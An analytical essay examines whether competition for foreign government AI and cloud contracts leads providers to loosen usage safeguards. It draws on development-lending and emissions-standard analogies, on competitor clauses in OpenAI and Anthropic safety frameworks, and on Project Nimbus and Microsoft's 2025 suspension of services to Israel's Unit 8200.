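# Whether competition for foreign market share pushes AI providers to loosen safeguards

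## The question, the two arguments and what would count as evidence

AI providers are companies that develop AI models or rent out the computing power to run them. They sell across borders to ministries, armies, police forces, banks and telephone companies. Most prohibit certain uses of their products, and they usually keep some way to detect and stop violations. Governments in Europe, Asia, the Gulf and Latin America now spend heavily to secure AI that they can control themselves, and providers compete for that money.

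People who study this market disagree about how competition affects safeguards. Some argue that a provider that insists on limits loses contracts to one that does not, so safeguards weaken with each sale. Others argue that buyers pay for dependability, so a provider known to bend its rules loses more business than it wins. Both are plausible claims about incentives, so only evidence from actual deals can show which is right. That evidence is hard to obtain and interpret because most contracts are confidential and companies also change their rules for reasons unrelated to foreign customers.

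### Safeguards that protect the buyer and safeguards that limit it

A safeguard is any measure by which a provider limits harmful use of its AI. Six kinds matter in foreign sales.

| Safeguard | What it is | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The provider's published rules on what customers may not do with its product | A rule against using a model to write fraudulent emails |
| Customer vetting, or "know your customer" | Checks on who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do, before or during access | A cloud company asks a new client for the names of its owners before renting it chips |
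| Government-use restriction | A rule that limits what state customers may do | A ban on mass surveillance of civilians |
| Refusal behaviour | Which requests a model, or a filter around it, declines to answer | A chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent |
| Monitoring | The provider's checks on how customers use the service | Software flags an account that keeps asking how to break into power stations |
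| Power to cut off service | The provider's ability to suspend a customer | A provider closes the account of a police force that broke its contract |

Some safeguards serve the customer's own interest. A bank, for example, wants its data kept secret and wants a chatbot that strangers cannot trick into emptying accounts. Other safeguards stop the customer from doing something it may want to do, such as a ban on surveillance when the customer is an interior ministry. Competition should push the two kinds in different directions, because a provider wins sales by adding protections for the buyer and may also win them by removing limits on the buyer. An announcement that a company has "strengthened safeguards" for a foreign government is therefore very little evidence either way unless we know which kind the company meant.

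The two can also conflict within a single product. For instance, Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers hold their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems. This protects customers by making their stored data unreadable to Microsoft, but it also prevents Microsoft from inspecting that data for abuse.

### Who competes abroad, and for what

The encryption example comes from *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the market for "sovereign AI". A sovereign deal is a sale or partnership through which a state seeks some national control over an AI system's data, hosting or behaviour. The largest sellers are American. Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips, reportedly earns about $30 billion from such deals, or 14% of its revenue. By June 2026 it had led or supported the building of "AI factories" (ready-made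 data centres for AI) in 25 countries. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell cloud services with local controls, and OpenAI sells partnerships to governments.

Meinhardt and colleagues found that the American cloud companies had expanded their sovereign products to preserve access to foreign markets, although these products cost more and are harder to run. Microsoft and Amazon have even promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. This shows that foreign competition changes what providers offer. But the changes the survey describes mostly protect the buyer, through local hosting, customer-held keys and operation by a domestic partner.

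American companies compete with two other groups of sellers. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. A ministry that runs one on its own machines has no provider that can monitor its use or cut it off. European firms, the best known of which is France's Mistral, offer freedom from American law. However, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, most of the smaller companies that market their products as sovereign build on foreign technology, so a buyer who leaves an American vendor may still be bound by an American company's terms.

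### Why competition might loosen safeguards

The argument for loosening needs four premises, and it fails if any one of them does.

The argument that competition loosens safeguards has four premises. First, buyers dislike limits. A security service that wants to search a population's phone records gains nothing from a rule against it, and even a customer with no such plan may resent a foreign company's right to judge its conduct. Second, a rival will sell without the limit. If every seller imposes the same rule, the buyer has to accept it or go without. Third, the sale matters to the provider, either for its revenue or because it opens a market in which early customers tend to stay. Fourth, the harm falls on others. The people a ministry watches are not parties to the contract, so the price need not reflect the harm to them. A deal can therefore suit both buyer and seller and still be a bad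 one, because of what economists call an externality.

A provider can loosen its safeguards to compete abroad without rewriting its published policy. It can grant one customer an exception, define a forbidden use narrowly or decline to ask how a customer uses its models. These steps are easier to take than an open policy change and harder to see.

The first premise is the weak point, because most customers never want to do what a usage policy forbids. A tax office buying a model to answer letters will choose on price, quality, language and where the data is stored, so a provider would not win its business by dropping a ban on weapons work. If few buyers care about limits, or those who do are mainly police and military bodies, even fierce competition across the whole market could put pressure on safeguards only in that part of it. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the worst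 harms are in that part of the market, but this is a narrower claim than the one usually made.

### Why it might not

The opposing argument also starts from what buyers want. Customers and their regulators value reliability. A hospital or bank that uses an AI system to deal with the public needs to know how the system will behave, and it may face legal penalties if the system behaves badly. Journalists, employees and courts also expose hidden arrangements, and customers elsewhere may then take their business away. A provider's reputation is slow to rebuild because buyers cannot observe most safeguards directly and have to rely on its record. Once a company has made a secret exception, buyers have less reason to trust its promise not to make another.

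However, safeguards that protect the buyer differ from safeguards that limit it. A purchaser that wants reliable service may not want a rule against its own surveillance programme. The conflict is sharpest over the provider's power to cut off service. People harmed by a customer's conduct can depend on a provider that is willing to use that power, but the customer cannot, and a government that has watched another government lose access may look for a supplier that cannot cut it off. The penalty for loosening safeguards also depends on someone finding out, and on other customers caring enough to switch providers. Surveys of buyers can test part of this, though buyers' answers can differ from the contracts they sign.

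### An invented example

Simple arithmetic shows how much turns on the chance of exposure. The figures here are invented.

A hypothetical provider is bidding for a foreign government contract worth $500 million. Dropping one limit would raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, for an expected gain of $100 million. The provider has $5 billion in other revenue and will lose 3% of it, or $150 million, if the public learns of the concession. If the chance of exposure is 50%, the expected loss is $75 million, so dropping the limit is profitable on average. It stops being profitable once the chance of exposure reaches 100/150, or about 67%.

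Suppose a rival now faces the same choice. The provider has a 40% chance of winning the contract if both companies keep the limit, 60% if only the provider drops it, and 20% if only the rival does. If both drop it, each has a 45% chance, because the buyer is then slightly more likely to buy from one of them. The table shows the provider's expected revenue from the contract minus its expected loss elsewhere, in millions of dollars.

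| Provider's choice | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 200 | 100 |
| Drop it, 50% chance of exposure | 225 | 150 |
| Drop it, 70% chance of exposure | 195 | 120 |

At 50%, each company does better by dropping the limit, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it, and each ends with 150 instead of the 200 it would have had if both had kept the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

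At a 70% chance of exposure, a provider does better to keep the limit if its rival keeps it (200 against 195), but to drop it if its rival has dropped it (120 against 100). The rival's loosening raises the break-even chance of exposure from 67% to 83%. There are therefore two stable outcomes, both providers keeping the limit or both dropping it, and which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. A credible public commitment, or a rule that binds both, helps a great deal in this case. At 50%, a mere promise does little, since each side gains by breaking it.

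The rival's loosening can make following it more or less attractive. If some customers elsewhere prefer the one provider that still has the limit and bring it an extra $25 million, keeping the limit yields $125 million, compared with $120 million from following. But the penalty for loosening may also shrink, because disappointed customers have no stricter company to move to, and that would make following even more attractive. Nobody outside these companies knows the real values, and the companies probably don't know them well either. The table leaves out the harm to the people on whom the buyer uses the product.

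### Loans with fewer conditions, cars with cleaner exhausts

Economists and political scientists have looked for both patterns in older markets. The closest parallel to the loosening argument is development lending. The World Bank attaches policy conditions to its loans, such as privatising a state company or publishing a budget, while China attaches few or none. A borrower with a Chinese offer has an alternative to the Bank, much as a ministry that can download a model has an alternative to a provider with rules.

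Angola is a clear example of the mechanism. Just before its civil war ended in 2002, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank planned to finance reconstruction in return for market reforms and greater transparency about public finances. China then offered a $2 billion loan secured on oil, and Angola accepted it.

Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, tested whether the Bank responds to such competition by setting fewer conditions. The study covers 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and relates the average number of conditions per World Bank project, in each country and year, to the aid that the country received from China and other lenders the year before. It uses a negative binomial model, which suits counts, and controls for fixed differences between countries and for changes common to all of them in a given year. More Chinese aid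 was associated with fewer conditions, while more aid from Western governments was associated with either no change or more conditions. This difference is what one would expect if the Bank was responding to a competitor, since Western governments are leading shareholders in the Bank and are unlikely to undercut it.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the paper, Hernandez (2015), reports 16% fewer conditions for each "log-point" increase in Chinese aid, meaning aid multiplied by about 2.7. The abstract of the published article reports 15% fewer for each percentage-point increase, which is a much larger effect and apparently a mistake. Even 16% looks too high. It is based on an estimate of about −0.15, which the 2015 paper calls a marginal effect. In this kind of model, a marginal effect is normally a change in the number of conditions, so the estimate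 would mean about 0.15 fewer conditions per loan. Loans most often carried between 10 and 20 conditions, so the reduction would be about 1%. Hernandez converts the estimate to a percentage with a formula meant for a different kind of coefficient. That formula also gives the implausible result that a 1% rise in French aid brings 219% more conditions.

The study has other limits. Its count gives a demand to privatise an industry the same weight as a demand to write a report. The figures for Chinese aid come from media reports, because China publishes no full record, and they begin only in 2000. The effect is not statistically significant in one specification, and it cancels out where Kuwait is also lending. It appears in the poorer countries but not in the middle-income ones. Hernandez had expected the opposite, reasoning that richer borrowers bargain harder. Angola itself is missing from the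 Bank's data on conditions.

McLean's later study, *Negotiating over Transparency*, partly answers this. It examined 807 World Bank projects approved between 2004 and 2017 to see which conditions borrowers avoided. Governments that voted with China at the United Nations and hosted more Chinese projects accepted fewer conditions overall. The difference was clearest for conditions that could hurt them politically, such as reforms that open a government's administration to scrutiny. A country one standard deviation further from China in its voting accepted about 1.1 more conditions on public administration, compared with an average of 2.1 in projects that had any. The question remains open, since McLean also cites earlier work that found no effect of Chinese aid on the strictness of the Bank's terms.

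Borrowers resisted some loan conditions more than others, so researchers studying AI should look for loosening first in the safeguards that limit the buyer most, such as government-use restrictions, and then at the average. The buyer's alternative must also be believable. Pakistan, with 280 Chinese-funded projects, could threaten to turn to China in a way that Argentina, with 67 and none before 2007, could not. The comparison is limited because AI models differ in quality and dollars do not, so a provider whose product is clearly better can keep terms that a lender could not.

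Car emission standards show the opposite pattern. California set strict standards early, and because it was too large a market to give up, manufacturers had reason to build to its rules and sell the same cars elsewhere. David Vogel called this the "California effect" in the 1995 book *Trading Up*. In a later essay collection, *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, Vogel and Kagan contrasted it with the popular belief that global competition starts a race to the bottom, and noted that nearly all scholars who had examined that belief disputed it. In *Exporting standards*, Bradford (2015) described how European Union rules spread through markets in a similar way, now often called the Brussels effect.

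Vogel and Kagan write that the California effect holds only "under certain circumstances", and it may not reach far beyond cars. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, used data on American states from 1977 to 1994 to test whether California led the others in total spending on pollution control. They found "at best a minor role". The difference probably lies in the product. Making one car for every market is cheaper than making two, but a factory only has to meet the rules of the place where it operates. AI can resemble either case. A single chatbot served to the whole world will tend to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, while a version built for one government, in that government's data centre, can have its own rules. Sovereign deals are the second type, so the California effect should be weakest in the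 part of the market where the buyers are governments.

### What developers' own frameworks say about rivals

Some AI developers have safety frameworks with rules that take competitors' behaviour into account. A safety framework sets out how a developer will test new models for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and what protections it will require.

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be the second, dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The post that introduced this version, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, contains the clearest competitor clause. It says that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm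 that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The conditions carry some weight, especially the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

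GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeated chief science officer Jared Kaplan's remark to *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

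The version now in force is 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest on a page updated on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning in full. If one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". An appendix then ties certain commitments to what rivals do:

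- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if it must.
- If one competitor adopts a markedly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, without necessarily delaying.

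When some rivals are careless and close behind, which is the situation the loosening argument is about, none of the three requires a pause. The policy says only that Anthropic "would strongly consider" one. But the company promises to maintain or improve its present protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether a model can be misused for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place. He also set out voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards the principles he proposes for legislation.

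The two frameworks are good evidence that leading developers accept one premise of the loosening argument, that a rival's lax safeguards can justify relaxing their own. But the developers justify this by the total risk to the world rather than by lost revenue. The clauses respond to a rival's model, not to a customer's demand, and don't mention foreign sales.

### Four tests for a case

A deal or dispute supports the claim that foreign competition loosens safeguards only to the extent that it passes four tests.

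*Did a safeguard change?* The best evidence is dated text from before and after the change, a contract that departs from the provider's standard terms, or a measured shift in what a model refuses. A critic's belief that a policy is too weak does not show that it used to be stronger. A lack of public reports proves little either way, because exceptions can go unpublished and refused sales seldom make the news.

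Timing alone is weak evidence that a provider loosened a safeguard because of a foreign sale. Large providers sign foreign deals almost every month, so nearly any change will fall close to one. Contract language, internal messages or a statement by an official who took part in the negotiation would be much stronger evidence. A particular foreign buyer is a less likely cause if the provider changed the rule for all its customers than if it changed the rule for that buyer alone.

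*Was a rival available to the buyer?* The World Bank studies show why this needs its own test. A buyer can win a concession because it is important, even without a competing provider, and that would reflect the buyer's bargaining power. Competition can be the cause only if the buyer had an alternative that was good enough, and free enough of the limit, to give the provider reason to fear losing the sale.

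*Can other causes be ruled out?* Four come up often.

A provider's home government may demand the change. States both restrain and promote their AI companies. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists export controls among the restraints and help with access to foreign markets among the forms of support. The US government can require stricter customer vetting as a condition of permission to export chips, and it can press for looser limits on its own use of AI, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If a government demand is the cause, it should appear in a licence, a law or a domestic contract, and the provider's behaviour should change even where no foreign rival is bidding.

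Training leading models costs so much that developers also seek money from foreign state funds, and the same state may be both investor and customer. A company that softens its stance towards a country because it needs the investment is influenced by foreign money rather than by competition for market share.

Foreign regulation can produce the changes that either argument predicts. A law may require every seller to block certain answers, or to add protections that none of them would have chosen. Regulation can be distinguished from competition because it binds all sellers in the country alike, so no provider gains an edge over another by complying. The distinction is less clear when a government makes an informal request to one company during a negotiation.

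The remaining cause is technical. Early filters blocked dangerous requests but also many harmless ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a security engineer's request for help testing her own network. As filters become more precise, a provider can refuse fewer requests without permitting more harm. Developers also exempt customers they have checked, and Anthropic allows trusted users to bypass some of its filters. A falling refusal rate alone therefore does not show that a provider has lowered its standards. Distinguishing better filters from lower standards requires separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, before and after the change, and providers seldom publish both.

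## Google, Amazon and Microsoft in Israel: contract terms and a service cutoff

Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government and army through Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement from 2021 whose terms Israel largely dictated. Microsoft bid for that contract and lost, but kept selling to the Ministry of Defense under its ordinary commercial terms. In September 2025, Microsoft relied on those terms to cut off part of its service to an Israeli intelligence unit. According to leaked documents, Google and Amazon had given up the right to do the same in the Nimbus agreement.

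Nimbus predates the AI deals of 2024 and later, but journalists uncovered its terms only in 2024 and 2025.

### The Nimbus tender

The Nimbus contract provides Israeli ministries, security services and army units with storage, computing power and AI tools. Google and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, won the contract over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM in April 2021 and signed it in May, according to *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021), a Reuters report published in Israel Hayom. The government said from the start that the military would be a customer.

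The first term is seven years, so the $1.2 billion comes to about $170 million a year for the two companies together, which is modest for businesses of their size. But the deal could bring in over $3 billion between 2023 and 2027 and run for as long as 23 years, according to internal Google documents obtained by The Intercept and cited in Privacy International's *Big Tech’s bind with military and intelligence agencies*.

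Before Google bid for the contract, one of its lawyers, Edward du Boulay, warned executives in an email on 10 December 2020 that if the company won, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He wrote that Israel would be able to change the contract unilaterally, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted use. He added that the business side believed this was the largest government purchase of public cloud services in the world. The email appears in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

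### What Google and Amazon gave up

The Intercept also found a 63-page overview of the contract on the Israeli government's procurement portal. According to the overview, only a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" applies to the cloud services, and the government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogues in any way. A separate document covers the online marketplace where Israeli agencies buy other companies' software on Google's cloud, and it rules out all restrictions, including rules on permitted use.

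In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published a joint investigation based on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. According to +972's account, which The Wire republished, Israel made two unusual demands.

The first was that Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service or they later change their policies. A company that suspended service anyway would face heavy financial penalties and legal action for breach of contract. Israeli officials feared that employees or shareholders would push a supplier to drop Israel, or that activists would sue in Europe to force it to. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, the limits that remained were that Israel may not break its own law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

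The second demand concerned foreign court orders that require a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. The contract requires the company to alert Israel anyway, within 24 hours, through a coded payment. The amount in shekels is the telephone dialling code of the country that received the data, followed by enough zeros to make four digits. A company would pay 1,000 shekels for giving data to American authorities (code 1) and 3,900 for giving it to Italian authorities (code 39). If the gag order prevented the company from identifying the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels, which would reveal only that some country had obtained data. The leaked papers show that Israeli officials knew this arrangement "might collide" with American law.

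Only the first demand is directly relevant to whether competition loosens safeguards. For one customer, it removes the provider's usage policy, any restriction on government use and the power to cut off service. The payment code instead protects the buyer's secrecy and weakens foreign courts.

### Google's assurances

Google has told the public and its staff that its normal rules apply to Nimbus. In the summer of 2024, a spokesperson told *Wired* and then *Time* that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". That October, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told employees the same and added that the contract was not designed for classified military information. When The Intercept asked about the adjusted terms, another spokesperson repeated the general statement and declined to discuss the adjustments. The Israeli Finance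 Ministry refused to release the adjusted terms because they are confidential.

After the 2025 leak, Google said that any suggestion of illegal activity was false and that it would never evade its legal obligations to the United States or any other country. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its duty to keep binding orders confidential. Neither company told the reporters whether it had ever sent a coded payment. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law was baseless, but confirmed that both companies are "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

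These denials are about obeying the law and barely address the ban on suspending service. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. It said that Nimbus has terms of service and an acceptable use policy that "govern it", which would be true even if the adjusted version of those terms applied. The lawyer's email, the procurement overview, the leaked contract and an internal Google report are evidence that the ban exists. The Google report, quoted by Privacy International, said the company was "not permitted to restrict" what the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency moved to its cloud. Because these documents come from both sides of the deal and are consistent, it is very likely that Google and Amazon accepted the restriction, though nobody outside the companies has shown that either ever wanted to suspend service to Israel and found that it could not.

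### Did the losing bidders refuse?

If Microsoft lost because it would not accept these terms, Nimbus would be nearly a textbook case of competition pushing providers to loosen safeguards. Some evidence suggests that it did. According to The Wire, the winners' willingness to accept the conditions was reportedly part of the reason they beat Microsoft. In a memo written some months after the signing, the government praised the two companies for agreeing to "subordinate" their own terms of service, and took this as a sign that they understood Israel's sensitivities. The Israeli business newspaper Globes wrote in 2026, in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, that Microsoft, unlike the Nimbus winners, had not agreed to extensive use of its technology by security forces in Israel or elsewhere.

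None of this shows that Microsoft was offered the clause and turned it down. The Algemeiner's *Israel's Project Nimbus* (2021) relayed a report by the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that Microsoft was already out of the running in March 2021, and gave no reason. It described Microsoft's recent promise of large investments in Israel as an apparent attempt to stay involved, which suggests that the company had not withdrawn on principle. Price and technical merit may have mattered more than the clause, as may data centres, which the winners undertook to build in Israel so that foreign regulators could not reach government data. It is not publicly known whether Oracle and IBM objected to the terms.

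The tender probably mattered even if no bidder refused. Du Boulay's email presents the contract as take-it-or-leave-it, and Google's executives could see that other large companies were bidding. In such a tender, the buyer doesn't need to use one supplier's offer to pressure another, because each bidder has to assume that a rival will sign if it doesn't.

### Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance

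Google's AI Principles, first published in 2018, listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Employees cited the list when they questioned Nimbus. Google removed the list in February 2025.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the revision on Google's blog. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They also called on companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

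This argument is about competition between countries. The post mentions no foreign customer or lost contract, and the most obvious beneficiary of the change was Google's business with the American military. The revision does widen what Google can offer foreign customers such as allied governments, but it is weak evidence that competition for foreign sales loosened the safeguard. Nimbus makes it weaker, because Google signed that contract almost four years before it dropped the pledge. The published principle evidently didn't stop the company from promising a foreign government unrestricted use, so Google didn't need to delete it to make such a sale.

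### The calls in the Netherlands

Microsoft's dispute with Israel began with a February 2025 Associated Press report on the Israeli military's use of the company's AI and cloud services in the Gaza war. In May, according to an AP report in Fortune, Microsoft acknowledged for the first time that it had sold the military these services. It said it had so far found no evidence that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

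On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, since 2022. The collection came to about 8,000 terabytes and was held on servers in the Netherlands. Sources told the reporters that the unit's informal motto was "a million calls an hour" and that it had turned to Microsoft because its own servers could not hold the calls of an entire population. The project followed a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*.

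Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including Israeli use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that Microsoft had therefore disabled specific subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry, including certain storage and AI services.

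Microsoft kept most of its relationship with the ministry. Smith said the company would continue to protect Israel's cybersecurity. Microsoft's final report on the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, lists software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation as what it still provides to the ministry. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the employee protests whom Microsoft had fired, complained in an AP report carried by SecurityWeek that the company had disabled "only a small subset of services to only one unit". Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the military from moving the work to its other Azure subscriptions, according to AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025).

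### Why Microsoft could act, and what it could not see

Microsoft could cut off the unit because the ministry was an ordinary customer. According to the final report, Microsoft relied on its standard terms, which ban mass surveillance of civilians and let it enforce the ban. It did not need added safeguards like those it had negotiated with G42, an Emirati AI company. The report discloses one exception to the normal terms. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave emergency help beyond those terms with the search for hostages, approving some Israeli requests and denying others.

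Microsoft did not know what the unit's files contained. It promises customers not to look at their content, and neither the company nor its lawyers opened the files during the investigation. They worked from Microsoft's records, such as invoices, internal documents and emails. These can show how much storage a customer buys and which AI services it runs, but not whose voices are in the files. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting because the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access".

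Microsoft had earlier found no evidence of harm. Privacy International concludes that a company that cannot look inside a customer's storage would have found none whether or not the abuse was happening. Any usage policy for cloud services has the same weakness, since a rule against mass surveillance does little if the provider learns of a breach only when someone leaks it. When The Guardian reported in November 2026 that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to use Amazon's facial recognition service, Amazon likewise replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*.

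Privacy International cites reports that Microsoft suspected some of its Israel-based staff of not being fully open about what they knew of the unit's work. Microsoft later announced changes that included a review of how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. Google had a formal arrangement in which its Nimbus operation included a team of Israeli nationals with security clearances, who could receive information from the state that they were not allowed to share with the company.

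### Pressure from outside and from staff

The sequence of events points to press coverage as the immediate cause. The project ran for about three years and Microsoft's first review found nothing, but a detailed article then led to a second review within nine days and a cutoff within 50. Employees also put pressure on the company. Protesters had interrupted Nadella's speech at its developer conference in May and occupied Smith's office in August, and Calcalist's *Microsoft cuts off Israel’s Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* notes that the decision followed months of such protests.

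Staff protest alone does not explain Microsoft's decision to suspend service, because Google and Amazon also faced protests and did not act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged both companies in late 2024 to address the risks of Nimbus. In April 2026, EFF reported that Amazon had ignored its letters and that Google had repeatedly promised a reply without taking meaningful action. In October 2026, several Google DeepMind employees resigned over the sale of AI for military use and complained of inadequate oversight, according to a Hebrew-language Ynet report (Wullman, 2026). The most visible difference between the companies is that Microsoft was free to suspend the customer, while Google and Amazon apparently were not.

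Microsoft also had commercial reasons to act. In his message to employees, Smith mentioned the "business value" of customers' trust in the company's privacy protections. The Dutch servers exposed Microsoft to European law. Globes reported that the company was thought to fear legal and regulatory trouble in Europe, and that campaigners had identified the servers there as its weak point. Since Europe is a far larger market than Israel, a company that cared only about revenue might have made the same decision. This fits the argument that exposure deters loosening, but there is no sign that Microsoft would have looked harder without the exposure.

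### What the cutoff cost Microsoft in Israel

Microsoft's Israeli business has since shrunk, only partly because of the cutoff. In May 2026 Globes reported that defence computing units had, by some estimates, moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in recent months. This left Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. Its contract with the Ministry of Defense was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, and several managers in its governance department left after an internal investigation into the office's dealings with the ministry.

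By August the Finance Ministry had also decided to replace Microsoft's Office programs with Google's equivalents. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) lists this among several setbacks for Microsoft, beginning with the loss of Nimbus. Ministries had been under instructions for years to move to the Nimbus winners, so Microsoft would have lost some of this business anyway. The cutoff is a more likely cause of the shift by defence units, because the Ministry of Defense had until then been slow to leave Microsoft. No published figures show how much business Microsoft lost to each cause or what the lost sales were worth.

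Microsoft responded by promising more safeguards rather than softening its terms. The final report lists stricter reviews before Microsoft signs national security contracts, periodic checks on how its policies apply as circumstances change, and an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns. The changes apply to dealings with security bodies around the world, according to a Hebrew-language Ynet report (Edelson, 2026). Microsoft has published few details, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews will be. Still, a company trying to win back the Israeli military's business would be unlikely to announce such changes.

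### The four tests

| Test | Nimbus | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|
| Did a safeguard change? | Yes. The contract removed limits that other customers accept | Yes, but Microsoft enforced a limit and then promised stricter vetting |
| Was the change tied to a foreign sale? | Yes. It is in the sale contract | It affected a foreign customer, but won no sale |
| Was a rival available to the buyer? | Yes. Five companies bid | Yes, though switching takes time |
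| Can other causes be ruled out? | Largely, except for the buyer's own bargaining power | No. Press reports, staff protests and European law all played a part |

The last row is the uncertain one for Nimbus. Israel's cloud tender was the largest in the world, and a single willing supplier might have accepted the same terms because the sale was worth so much. But a lone supplier could also have refused, knowing that Israel had no alternative. Israel had five bidders, and the leaked memo shows that officials valued the winners' willingness to make concessions. Competition and bargaining power both contributed, but the available documents don't show how much each mattered. It is much clearer that the two companies made the exception to win a foreign contract, since no American demand, law or improvement in filtering technology accounts for it.

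It is harder to tell whether Microsoft loosened its safeguards in the years before the cutoff. The company hosted a vast store of military data for three years without establishing what it was, and this failure to ask looks like a loosening. But Microsoft might equally have been keeping its promise of privacy, or its local staff might have misled it. Its sales interests would explain why it didn't ask, but no document yet shows that they were the cause.

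### When one provider enforces alone

The unit seems to have lost little data. Ynetnews reported that it hastily moved the collection out of the Netherlands after the August article, weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. Copying 8,000 terabytes takes about a week over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, and the public review lasted almost six weeks. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) relates that Israeli officials told the press they had backed everything up and that the cutoff did "no damage" to operations, though they had every reason to say so. Losing the AI tools that searched the recordings may have hurt the unit more than losing the storage, since Ynetnews' *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* estimated that moving to a new provider, including adaptation and training, could take months.

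Many retellings overstate how much is known about where the recordings went. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move them to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the military commented, and Microsoft's final report cites public reporting as its source for the plan. The military uploaded the photographs on Amazon's servers in early 2024, more than a year before the cutoff, so they do not show whether the recordings went there. It is also unclear which contract would cover the recordings. The Wire cites Israeli security sources who say the army has used Nimbus infrastructure extensively, while Ynetnews describes the military's cloud as separate from Nimbus.

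If the recordings did go to Amazon under the Nimbus terms, Microsoft's enforcement moved them from a provider that could cut the unit off to one that could not. The people whose calls the unit had recorded would be no better protected, and arguably worse, because they would also lose any help European courts might have given them. Microsoft would have lost part of its Israeli business as a result, leaving it in the position of the provider in the invented bidding example that keeps a limit after its rival has dropped it. The Nimbus clause makes that position harder to escape, because Amazon and Google could not follow Microsoft's lead even if they came to agree with it.

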